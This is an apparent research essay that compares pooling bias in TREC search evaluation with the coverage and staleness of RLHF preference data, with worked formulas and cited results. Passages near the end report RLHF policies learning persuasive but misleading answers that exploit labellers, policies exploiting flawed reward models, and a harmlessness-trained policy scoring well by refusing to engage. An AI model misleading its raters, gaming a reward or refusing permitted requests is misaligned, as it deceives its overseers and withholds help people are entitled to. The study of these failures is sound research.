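All the contributors favoured title words and found many of the same documents, so leaving one out removed few from the pool. AQUAINT's variety allowed the team to detect the bias, though not to prevent it. The terabyte pools had no run like sab05ror1 to reveal such a bias.

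A high titlestat alone does not prove bias. A small web collection from TREC-8 had a titlestat of 0.850, so the team built another run modeled on sab05ror1 and had an assessor judge its first 15 unjudged documents for each query. The assessor found less than one new relevant document per query, which suggests the collection was nearly complete. This is a better test than leaving out a contributor because it brings in a system that works differently.

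Buckley and colleagues had only circumstantial evidence of bias in the terabyte collections. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments in the TREC 2006 Terabyte Track* (Soboroff, 2007) describes an attempt to get more evidence. Assessors judged a shallow pool and then a random sample of further documents, and the systems ranked somewhat differently under the two sets of judgments. This is consistent with bias, but sampling can also produce differences by chance.

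In search evaluation, unjudged documents can only lower a run's score, so if a new method beats the old ones on a biased collection, the improvement is almost certainly real. But researchers can miss other improvements because they don't show up in the scores. Buckley and colleagues gave the example of a system that matches concepts instead of specific words, which is roughly what neural systems did a decade later.

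### Pools built from one kind of system

In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) tested whether pools from traditional systems are fair to neural ones. They used runs from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning Track, which had one task for ranking documents and another for ranking passages. About 70% of the runs in each task were neural. They built pools of depth 10 from a random half of the traditional runs or a random half of the neural ones, then used these pools to score the runs they had left out. When they included one of a group's runs in a pool, they also included all of that group's similar runs.

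They then compared the resulting rankings with those from a pool of all the runs. The table gives the average tau over ten random splits. The scores are NDCG@10, a measure of the first ten results that gives more credit for highly relevant items and for higher positions.

| Pool built from | Systems ranked | Tau, documents | Tau, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional runs | Traditional | 0.77 | 0.79 |
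| Traditional runs | Neural | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Neural runs | Traditional | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Neural runs | Neural | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Traditional pools ranked neural systems badly, and did even worse with mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant result. With MRR, tau was -0.12 for documents and 0.004 for passages, so the order was no better than chance. MRR is fragile here because one unjudged document in first place can cut a query's score from 1 to a half or less.

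However, the neural pools ranked traditional systems at least as well as the traditional pools did, which is unexpected if a pool simply favours systems like those that built it. One reason may be that the neural pools were larger, since they were built from half of the neural runs (about 13) and the traditional pools from half of the traditional runs (five or six). Neural runs also found more relevant items near the top of their rankings. And because most runs in the full pool were neural, the standard of comparison favoured them. The paper acknowledges that more numerous and varied traditional runs might have done better. The experiment shows that a small traditional pool is unsafe for evaluating neural systems, but it doesn't separate the effect of the pool's size from the effect of its being traditional.

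### When each query has one label

The Deep Learning Track grew out of MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of queries from the Bing search engine. For each query, an assessor looked at ten passages that Bing had retrieved and picked one, or occasionally more, that answered it. The assessors did not have to find every good passage, or the best one, so 94% of the 6,980 queries in the development set have only one known relevant passage. A public leaderboard ranked systems by how high they placed that passage.

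By 2021, the systems' top results were arguably better than the labelled passages. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) examined a neural system that had fallen to 30th on the leaderboard. On 5,112 queries, the system's first result was not the labelled passage, and crowd workers who saw the two side by side preferred the system's result 58.6% of the time. A ranker that always put the labelled passage first would have had a perfect score, so the paper called the neural system "better than perfect".

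The workers were not very reliable. When the system's first result was the labelled passage, they still preferred its second result to that passage about a third of the time. But random error pulls preferences towards 50%, so such error cannot explain why they favoured the system.

The team then pooled the first result from each of 12 systems for 500 queries, paid for 4,210 comparisons, and made the winning passage for each query the new label. The system ranked first in their set fell to seventh. The hypothetical perfect ranker, which had scored 1 on the old labels, scored 0.33, below 12 of the 16 real systems. Most of the systems that beat it had supplied candidates for the new labels, which will have helped them, so the comparison exaggerates the perfect ranker's failure. This advantage less easily explains the changes of order among the contributing systems, since they all had candidates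 in the pool.

Sparse labels can also bias the systems trained on them. In 2021 the track's organisers enlarged the document collection from 3.2 to 11.9 million, but all the relevant documents in the training labels still came from the 2.7 million kept from the old collection. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track*, checked how often systems returned those old documents. A random ranker would fill 22.5% of its top ten with them. Most systems returned more, which is reasonable because Microsoft had built the old collection around queries like these, but some reached about 72%.

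Those systems did very well on the sparse labels, which mark only old documents as relevant, but were not the best on NIST's fuller judgments. The organisers had taken a fresh copy of every page, old and new, so the systems must have picked up some subtler difference between the two groups. When the organisers removed the new documents from both the rankings and NIST's judgments, the tau between the two evaluations rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

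### Pools that run out of judging budget

The track's main test collections used fuller judgments than MS MARCO's. Assessors first judged a depth-10 pool. A classifier called HiCAL then learned from their judgments and repeatedly picked the unjudged document most likely to be relevant. Somewhat like sab05ror1, it searches from known relevant documents instead of the query's words, so it can find documents that no run has ranked highly.

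The ordinary leave-out test does not work here, because the classifier may find the deleted documents again. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *TREC Deep Learning Track*, therefore simulated the whole process. They removed one team's unique relevant documents from the first pool, ran the classifier again, and rescored every run. They ran ten trials for each of 11 teams and ten more with no team left out, for a total of 120 on the 2019 document task. Most runs kept the same rank in most trials, and the changes in rank were small.

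Voorhees reported similar stability in slides for CLEF (2020), a European search evaluation conference. Only one of 5,760 comparisons on three collections had a tau below 0.92. Voorhees still described the track's collections as "fair, probably (?) reusable".

The doubt is justified because the simulation counted as irrelevant any document that assessors had not originally judged, so it could not reveal relevant documents that the entire process had missed. It also removed one team at a time and left similar teams in place. The contributors were also growing more alike, as the share of submitted runs that used large pretrained language models rose from 44% in 2019 to 85% in 2022.

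The method broke down in 2021, when the passage collection grew from 8.8 million to 138 million while the judging budget stayed about the same. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too many Relevants*, concluded that the resulting collection was not reusable. The budget ran out while assessors were still finding relevant documents, so measures that depend on finding all of them were unreliable even for the systems that had built the pool. Measures of the first few results were uninformative because the maximum score was easy to get for many queries. The usual quality checks also failed, since they rely on the systems' scores.

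*Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers repaired the process in 2022. They spent the whole budget on passages, skipped near-duplicates, and chose harder queries. They also set a rule to keep judging each query until less than 40% of its judged passages were relevant. In 2021, 17 queries never reached that point. All 76 queries kept in 2022 did, but only because the organisers rejected those that did not, so the repair depended partly on avoiding questions with many good answers. An assessor dropped a query at once if at least half of the first 100 judged passages were relevant.

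### Rankers based on large language models

Later work on rankers built from large language models found a different problem. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), two new annotators per query re-judged passages from the 2019 Deep Learning collection. They often disagreed with the original assessors, but the ranking of systems changed little (tau = 0.897). The exceptions were closed commercial language models and systems trained to imitate them, which often dropped in rank.

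The team suspects that years of development against the same test set have fitted these systems to the opinions of its original assessors. When the team scored human annotators as if they were search systems, the practical ceiling was an NDCG@10 of about 0.81. The best rankers had already reached 0.78 to 0.80, so their scores on this collection are barely distinguishable from those of people. Since the annotators re-judged only documents already in the pool, the study does not test whether such rankers lose credit for retrieving unjudged ones. It suggests that labels can become less useful through repeated use even when the pool was fair to begin with.

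### Why TREC-8 held up

All of this is consistent with the re-judging of TREC-8, in which neural systems found too few new relevant documents to matter. The table compares TREC-8 with the collections that Buckley and colleagues distrusted. The figures are theirs, except the number of TREC-8 judgments, which comes from NIST.

| Collection | Documents | Judged per query | Documents per judgment | Share of judged documents relevant |
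|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 528,000 | 1,737 | 300 | 5.4% |
| AQUAINT | 1.03 million | 756 | 1,370 | 17.4% |
| Terabyte 2004 | 25 million | 1,189 | 21,000 | 18.3% |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25 million | 906 | 27,600 | 23.0% |

TREC-8's pool was varied and deep for its size, and assessors were finding few relevant documents by the time they reached the bottom. AQUAINT's pool was varied but not deep for its size, and the terabyte collections' pools were neither. Yilmaz and colleagues simulated pools that were much shallower than TREC-8's and came from far fewer runs.

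AQUAINT weakens the argument that only a "magical" system would get a badly unfair score, since the run from Sabir was barely above average. When a pool is shallow for its collection, a system only has to differ from the systems that built the pool to get such a score.

The share of judged documents that are relevant is a useful warning sign, but no threshold is safe. AQUAINT's 17% would easily have satisfied the 2022 rule. The figures are not strictly comparable, because using a classifier to select likely documents raises the share. Still, a rule about how many relevant documents remain cannot show whether the missing ones are of a different kind.

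### Preference data as a shallow, uniform pool

A preference dataset is a shallow and uniform pool, with only a few responses per prompt, often from one model or several closely related ones. It is also open to the same crowding, because a model produces each kind of response in proportion to its probability, and its usual kind therefore makes up most of the pool.

Suppose the initial policy answers in its usual style 99% of the time and in another style 1% of the time, and developers label 30,000 pairs of its responses. About 600 pairs will compare one style with the other, and about three will compare two answers in the rarer style. If training then moves the policy to using each style half the time, a quarter of all pairs will compare two answers in the originally rare style, and the reward model will have to judge them after seeing only about three such comparisons. Adding a few hundred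 responses from a model that normally writes in that style would help far more than labeling ten times as many pairs from the initial policy, which would yield only about 30 such comparisons.

A leave-one-model-out test would have the same weakness as the terabyte collections, because other models from the same family would still be in the data. Leaving out the whole family would be more informative. Better still, developers could copy the check on the small web collection by having people label some responses from a very different model, or from human writers, and checking whether the reward model's scores match those labels.

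As an easy counterpart to titlestat, developers could also measure how often preferred responses have some surface feature, such as bullet points or an opening that restates the question, and compare that rate with the rate in good human answers to the same prompts. A large gap would be a reason to look further, though some features are common because people like them.

Developers could not easily copy the 2022 repair, because a reward model has to score answers to open-ended requests too.

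The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. The HelpSteer3-Preference results suggest that what a reward model learns from one model's responses can carry over to another's. A uniform dataset may therefore do less harm than an equally uniform pool, if the qualities that make an answer good are much the same in the new style as in the old. But learning from labels can also introduce errors that a pool cannot. The rankers that came to favour old documents had picked up a pattern from the source of their labels, and a reward model could likewise learn to favour the style of whichever model usually won.

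A rising score for a drifted policy is less reassuring than a search system's win on a pool biased against it, because a reward model can overrate unfamiliar responses as well as underrate them.

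## The case for labelling the current model's own outputs

When a new search system works differently from the ones that built a pool, evaluators can add its top results to the pool and judge them. RLHF developers can do something similar by sampling responses from the current policy, asking people to compare them, and retraining the reward model before the policy drifts much further. On this view, preference labels soon go out of date, and developers should budget for replacing them.

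### Weekly labelling in 2022 and 2023

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected labels on their current model's outputs. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its responses, and added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones. Then they trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the cycle roughly once a week.

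One team worried that reward models were less reliable at high scores. They split their labelled data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The team thought this happened because the data had too few labelled responses good enough to score that high, which a well-trained policy can supply.

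Crowdworkers preferred the policies from the weekly process, but those policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the earliest models. They trained another on the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of three sources: the earliest models, models that wrote several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence because people both labelled the data and judged the resulting policies. However, the newer responses were also better, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mixture helped because some responses came from newer models or because they were of higher quality.

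The final reward model predicted held-out labels with 74% accuracy on responses from the earliest models, 70% on the best-of-several responses and 67% on responses from the weekly policies. This reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so the decline doesn't show that the labels went stale. Bai and colleagues concluded that good responses are harder to tell apart. A reward model may therefore learn less from each comparison of a better policy's outputs.

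Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger operation, in which Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round of training, it collected labels on the latest version's outputs, because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution".

Meta kept the old labels from public datasets of other models' outputs in its training mixture because they did no visible harm, and it thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. It also found that discarding old data can make the policy worse. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned the policy only on the best samples from the version before, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

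Sun, Li and colleagues observed in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) that some teams train on the policy's own outputs from the start and others begin with an existing dataset, with no clear guidelines for choosing. Lambert describes many rounds of training, but these need not all include new preference labels.

### Fresh samples scored with old labels

Many experiments cited in favour of on-policy data compare online methods, which sample new responses from the policy throughout training, with offline methods, which use a fixed set of responses. The online methods usually score the new responses with a reward model trained on the old labels, so the comparison tests the effect of new samples without new human judgments.

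The best-known offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy so that, in each labelled pair, the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the initial policy.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared online and offline training on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges to relabel all the pairs. For the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. For the online runs, they trained a proxy model of the same size on the pairs, then used it to label the policy's new responses. Both used the same loss function, which is closely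 related to DPO's.

At the same KL divergence from the initial policy, the online policies generally beat a fixed opponent more often than the offline policies did, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse with more training.

To find the cause, the team saved every labelled pair from the online runs, shuffled the pairs and trained offline policies on them. This gave the offline policies the same coverage, but they hardly improved except on the chat data. Heavy shuffling hurt performance but slight shuffling did not, which suggests that a policy can learn from somewhat stale samples. The team also trained offline policies on the much better responses of the finished online policies, but the resulting policies were still only slightly better than the initial policy.

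These results are evidence that old labels can remain useful as the policy drifts. The online policies were better even though they received no new gold labels, only the old ones as extended by the proxy model. The labels still lost value, because the proxy agreed with the gold model less often as the policy drifted.

How much fresh samples help seems to depend on how much the policy has to change. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) set up artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on response length. They had the policy write between 64 and 256 responses at a time, then trained it on 64 at a time, so in larger batches the last responses were out of date by the time the policy learned from them.

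Smaller, fresher batches worked better when the best response was the shortest possible, which the initial policy rarely wrote, but batch size made little difference when the best response was of average length. Fresh samples had a larger advantage when the labelled responses were very different in length from the initial policy's. They also did better in a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which again used a reward model trained on a fixed set of labels.

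### Which responses the data has to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* gives a theoretical reason for the gap. DPO can guarantee a good policy only if the labelled data covers every response that any policy might give. Reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty needs the data to cover only responses from policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy.

The proof uses a toy case with three possible responses. The initial policy writes the first two and never the third, so the third is missing from the data. DPO treats β times the log ratio between the new policy's probability and the old one's as the reward. Suppose that after training this reward is only 0.05 too low for both labelled responses. With β at 0.1, each of them ends up with e^(−0.5), or 0.61, times the probability it should have. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing 39% goes to the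 third response. More than a third of the time, the policy now gives a response that nobody has judged. This doesn't show up in the DPO loss, which is computed only from labelled pairs.

Reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The policy would incur a huge penalty as soon as it wrote the third response. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. That limit is loose. It is 20 when R is 1 and β is 0.1, and a policy can move far outside the dataset's coverage at a much lower KL. So covering responses near the starting policy is a weaker requirement than covering everything, but developers may still fail to meet it.

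The theory suggests fixing DPO by adding a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task, this hybrid raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. Part of the benefit of on-policy data therefore requires no new labels.

When DPO fails on old data, the cause may lie as much in how it learns from pairs as in the data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) argues that when coverage is limited, methods like DPO often widen the gap within a pair by making both responses less likely, which pushes probability towards unseen responses. The paper's method instead gives each response its own target, based on the share of the initial policy's responses that score no higher. It can also use old responses. On a set of programming problems, its solutions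 passed 32.7% of tests on average, against 30.2% for DPO.

### When other models' responses work better

Sun and colleagues tested fresh labels more directly. They treated PairRM, a small preference model, as the true judge and had it label both existing responses from UltraFeedback and new responses from the policy being trained. They trained each policy with two rounds of DPO, trying every combination of the two kinds of data. The table shows each policy's length-corrected win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge.

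| Responses used in training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then existing | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 did best with its own responses throughout. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from existing responses as from its own in the first round, then improved greatly with its own in the second. Phi-2 did slightly better with existing responses in every comparison, but its scores were so low and so close together that they are weak evidence.

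The team's explanation is that a policy first needs varied data to learn what people prefer, and later needs good data to refine what it already does. This partly restates the results, because the team decides which stage a model is in by seeing which data helps it. They also propose predicting the stage by estimating whether the existing responses or the policy's own are closer to what an ideal policy would write.

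A simpler reading is that a weak policy writes two poor answers, and a label on the pair says only which is less poor. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, provide some support for it. They show that if preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the initial policy, π₀ and π_l cancel, and DPO simply teaches the policy to imitate the preferred responses. It can then do no better than those responses.

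The experiments fit the formula. Better preferred responses consistently produced a better policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Raising the quality of both still helped when the gap between them stayed constant.

This seems to contradict the Google DeepMind test, in which excellent responses hardly helped. That may be because both responses in each pair came from the same finished policy. If the preferred and rejected responses are very similar, the ratio in the formula is close to 1 everywhere, so the policy has little to learn. However, nobody has tested the two set-ups side by side.

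Labels on the policy's own outputs are valuable because they correct mistakes the policy actually makes, not because they are recent. Labels on better outputs are also useful, since they show the policy something it cannot yet do. As the policy improves, it has less to gain from other models' responses, so the case for on-policy labels should become stronger.

### What to carry over between rounds

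A team that labels in rounds has to decide what to do with the earlier labels, the earlier reward models and the trained policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the options over four simulated rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced the labellers and labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The reward models trained on its labels had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

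Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a mixed sample of the same size from all rounds, was somewhat worse. Averaging the successive reward models was no better than using the latest one, although combining them worked better with the larger reward models.

All of these approaches improved greatly on a single round. Past a KL divergence of about 200, the first round's policies collapsed to negative gold scores, while the fourth round's stayed positive. The policies trained on only the newest labels are the clearest evidence for fresh labels. Their reward models had no more labels than the first round's, so fresh labels must have helped in some way other than by adding data. The extra benefit from pooling is harder to interpret, because a pool of four rounds is four times as large and the experiment had no equally large set of labels on the initial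 policy alone.

Restarting the policy from its initial version in every round was the safest choice. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover once it had learned to exploit a flawed reward model, even when the next reward model was better. Restarting may also help explain why old labels stayed useful, because each new policy passes again through the early stages of drift, which the old labels cover.

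The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The models were tiny by current standards, so the three-round figure may not generalise. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a similar method with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The method ran for three rounds, retraining the preference model on all past data each time and restarting the policy. The resulting policy beat the offline alternatives.

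Mixing old and new labels also has theoretical support. In Tang, Chen and He's bound on a reward model's error, the factor C rises as coverage worsens, and the labelled data can come from several policies. If a share s of the data comes from the current policy, and the prompts match, no response can be more than 1/s times as likely under that policy as in the data, so C cannot exceed 1/√s. With a tenth of the labels on current outputs, C is at most 3.2, however far the policy has drifted from the rest of the data.

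In the earlier odd-format example, replacing a tenth of the data with labels on the current policy's outputs lowers C from 15.8 to 2.3. If the reward model's typical error stays at 0.05, its worst possible average error falls from 0.79 to 0.11. The typical error might rise, because the reward model has to learn the new format from fewer examples. Still, the calculation suggests that a modest batch of fresh labels removes most of the risk, and that another will be needed once the policy has moved again.

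Scoring more of the policy's responses with the old reward model cannot replace labelling them. In the same analysis, using more prompts and more responses per prompt reduces sampling noise but does not change the error from poor coverage.

### When the current policy misleads its labellers

New labels are only as good as the labellers' ability to judge the new outputs. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) cites 2024 work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF moved models from truthful answers towards persuasive but misleading ones that exploited biases in human feedback. If that happens, labelling the current policy's outputs rewards it for misleading people.

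Xu shows mathematically that a small bias can have a large effect, because a tiny change in rewards can abruptly switch the best policy between two kinds of response whose rewards are nearly equal. Suppose labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain right one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer's reward is then 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^2, or about 7.4. If the initial policy gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the trained one gives it 45% of the time. Collecting ten times as many labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 55%.

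Defenders of fresh labels can reply that older labels have the same bias. The same people would have favoured confident answers a year earlier, and a reward model trained on their choices would have learned to do so too. That is a fair point, but early policies may have produced few convincing errors. Each further round gives the policy another chance to learn errors that labellers miss, and labellers then approve those errors in the next batch.

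It is better to improve the judging along with the sampling, as the Skywork team did by giving people search engines and AI assistance. Xu's analysis also implies that a small extra reward for something a program can check, such as a correct final answer, can decide a near-tie in favour of the better response. Neither remedy helps much with advice whose quality becomes clear only months later, and fresh labels on such questions may do harm.

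### Which outputs to label next

A policy can write far more than people can read, so someone has to choose which outputs to label. Search evaluators similarly had to choose which documents in a pool to judge. Move-to-front pooling, a 1998 method, keeps taking documents from a run as long as they are relevant and lowers that run's priority when one is not. It found 79% of the relevant documents while assessors judged 48% of the nonrelevant ones. In a pool with TREC-8's proportions, that would mean judging about half the documents, and a random half would contain only about half of the relevant ones.

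Bandit pooling treats each run like a slot machine with an unknown payout rate. It balances drawing from runs that have produced many relevant documents against trying others that might produce more. Voorhees found in simulation that the method is biased towards systems that resemble the most productive run.

Preference labelling has no equivalent of a relevant document, so active selection is used to find informative pairs, often by picking those for which the reward model gives each response a close to 50% chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the difference in rewards is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. Labelling a pair at 50% therefore gives about 14 times as much information as labelling a pair whose predicted rewards differ by four points.

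That calculation assumes that people's choices on close pairs follow the formula, and *Llama 2* gives a reason for caution. Its safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of safety pairs that they had rated as significantly different, but on only 55.3% of those they had rated as negligibly different or were unsure about. Annotators also agreed with one another less on similar pairs. Some uncertain pairs are well worth labelling because they contain a kind of response the reward model wasn't trained on, but others are ties, and labelling those uses up the budget on random choices.

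Training several reward models and choosing pairs on which they disagree helps to separate real ties from pairs the models haven't learned to judge, because the models should agree on real ties. But models trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes. If they all overrate a new trick, they will confidently agree on pairs that show it, and the method won't select those pairs. TREC's terabyte pools had a similar weakness because they were built from runs that all favoured title words.

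Reinforcement learning narrows the range of what a policy writes, so pairs of responses from the latest version alone may be nearly identical. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by having crowdworkers talk to several versions at once, from different rounds and points in training.

The same project shows how a sensible selection rule can distort a dataset. To find as many weaknesses as possible, the team asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses and choose the more harmful of two at each turn. The conversations grew steadily more harmful, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to someone who keeps pressing. The policy could score well on harmlessness by refusing to engage, and it had little chance to learn to explain why a request was harmful or to talk the person out of it. The team partly made up for this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers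 to choose the best response in future.

Reserving part of each labelling batch for a random sample of the current policy's outputs would catch confident mistakes that active selection skips. It would also give an unbiased estimate of how often the reward model is wrong. Recording each pair's probability of entering the dataset would let later users correct for the selection.

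## The case for statistical correction with inferred metrics and importance weights

Researchers who know how a sample was drawn can often correct for what it over-represents. If a pollster calls rural voters at twice the normal rate, giving each of their answers half weight removes the distortion. Search researchers have used this idea to score systems from a small random sample of a pool, and RLHF researchers have used it to adapt old preference labels to a new policy. If the correction worked well enough, developers could keep one dataset throughout training and change only each label's weight.

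### Judging a sample of the pool

*A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance* (Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz, 2005) proposed scoring search systems from a random sample of judgments. *A Practical Sampling Strategy for Efficient Retrieval Evaluation* (Aslam and Pavlu, 2007) explained the statistics by comparing them with an election poll. If a quarter of the first 1,000 documents in a run are relevant, an assessor who judges 50 of them at random will get within 0.12 of the true precision 95% of the time, and one who judges 500 will get within 0.038.

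The assessor can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily near the top, where relevant documents probably are. Suppose the assessor samples the top 500 documents at 1.5 times the uniform rate and the bottom 500 at half of it. Dividing the count of relevant documents from the top half by 1.5, and the count from the bottom half by 0.5, keeps the estimate right on average. If all the relevant documents are in the top half, the margin for 500 judgments shrinks from 0.038 to 0.028. If they are all in the bottom half, the margin grows to 0.058, but the estimate is still unbiased.

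More generally, evaluators can divide each judgment by its inclusion probability, the chance that the document would be sampled. A relevant document with a 1 in 50 chance then counts as 50 relevant documents. On TREC data, this method ranked systems with a tau of 0.85 when assessors had judged less than 2% of the pool. It can't correct for documents that had no chance of being sampled.

### Inferred AP

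In 2006 Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, gave a simpler method that uses a uniform random sample of a pool. They started by describing AP as the average result of a random experiment:

1. Pick one of the query's relevant documents at random and find its rank in the run.
2. Pick a rank at random between 1 and that rank, inclusive.
3. Output 1 if the document there is relevant and 0 if it is not.

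On average, steps 2 and 3 give the precision at the rank of the document from step 1. Step 1 averages these precisions over all relevant documents, counting any that the run missed as zero. The average result is therefore exactly AP.

With only a sample of judgments, evaluators can estimate what the experiment would give. Take a sampled relevant document at rank k. With probability 1/k, step 2 picks that document, which is known to be relevant. Otherwise it picks one of the k − 1 documents above. Any of those outside the pool count as not relevant, as usual. For those inside the pool, the best guess is the share of relevant documents among the ones that assessors have judged. This gives

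expected precision at k = 1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × (p/(k − 1)) × (r + ε)/(r + n + 2ε)

Here p is the number of documents above rank k that are in the pool. Assessors have judged r of those relevant and n not relevant. The tiny constant ε only prevents a division of zero by zero. Inferred AP is the mean of this quantity over the sampled relevant documents, again counting zero for those the run missed.

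Suppose a relevant document is at rank 10, six of the nine documents above it are in the pool, and assessors have judged three of those six and found two relevant. Ignoring ε, the expected precision is 1/10 + (9/10) × (6/9) × (2/3), or 0.5. In effect, the formula counts four of the six pool documents as relevant. If assessors had judged none of the six, the last fraction would be ε/2ε, so the formula would count half of them as relevant, which is a generous estimate far down a ranking.

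Yilmaz and Aslam tested the measure on TREC-8 by deleting judgments at random and comparing the resulting scores with mean AP on the full set. They also tested bpref, an earlier measure that uses only judged documents. The errors in the table are root-mean-square differences from the full-set score.

| Judgments kept | Error, inferred AP | Error, bpref | Tau, inferred AP | Tau, bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
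| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Keeping 5% of the judgments leaves about 87 per query, including about five relevant documents, so inferred AP works well with few judgments. Comparing the two measures by their error relative to AP overstates inferred AP's advantage over bpref, because bpref was not designed to match AP. When used to rank systems, inferred AP put about 8% of pairs of systems in the wrong order and bpref about 10%.

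The test's design also favoured the method. The researchers created the gaps at random and took the right answer from the same pool. They also redrew any sample that contained no relevant document, which hides the trouble a small sample would have with queries that have few relevant documents.

### Documents outside the pool

If eight of the nine documents above rank 10 are instead outside the pool, and assessors have judged the ninth relevant, the estimate is 1/10 + (9/10) × (1/9) × 1, or 0.2. If all eight outside documents are relevant, the true precision is 1. A novel system that finds relevant documents nobody has judged would produce a ranking like this, and inferred AP would underrate it about as badly as ordinary AP does.

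Judging a larger sample of the pool would not correct for relevant documents outside it. When assessors have judged the whole pool, inferred AP equals ordinary AP, which counts documents outside the pool as irrelevant. Using inferred AP on the AQUAINT collection would have saved judging effort but left the bias towards title words unchanged.

Yilmaz and Aslam partly had growing collections in mind. They suggested that when a collection gains documents over time, evaluators can treat the known relevant documents as a random subset of all the relevant ones. That assumption would have failed in the 2021 Deep Learning Track, because some systems learned to tell old documents from new ones.

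A stratified version of inferred AP, published in 2008, lets organisers use a deeper pool. They divide the pool into layers, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. For example, they might judge every document that any run ranked in its top 10, a fifth of those ranked between 11 and 100, and 2% of the rest. The formula then estimates the share of relevant documents separately for each stratum.

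Suppose again that a relevant document is at rank 10. Four of the documents above it are in the top stratum, where assessors have judged all four and found three relevant. The other five are in the second stratum, where they have judged two and found one relevant. The expected number of relevant documents above rank 10 is 3 + 5 × 0.5, or 5.5. Adding the document at rank 10 gives an expected precision of 6.5/10, or 0.65. The final average has to be weighted too, since each relevant document found in a stratum sampled at a rate of one fifth represents five relevant documents.

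Stratifying can reduce the number of judgments needed. Aslam and Pavlu reported that uniform sampling needed about five times as many judgments as a well-chosen non-uniform sample to be equally accurate. Stratifying also gives unusual systems a better chance of having their documents judged, because a document that one run ranked 600th can now enter the sample. But each relevant document sampled at 2% counts 50 times, so finding a few by chance can change a system's score. A document that no contributing run returned still can't be sampled.

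### Adjusting a novel system's score

Another approach is to leave the judgments alone and correct the final score. *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias* (Webber and Park, 2009) proposed estimating how biased a pool is against a system that did not contribute to it, then raising that system's score to compensate. The obvious way to estimate the bias is to run leave-one-out tests on the systems that did contribute, but Webber and Park pointed out that this assumes the new system resembles the old ones.

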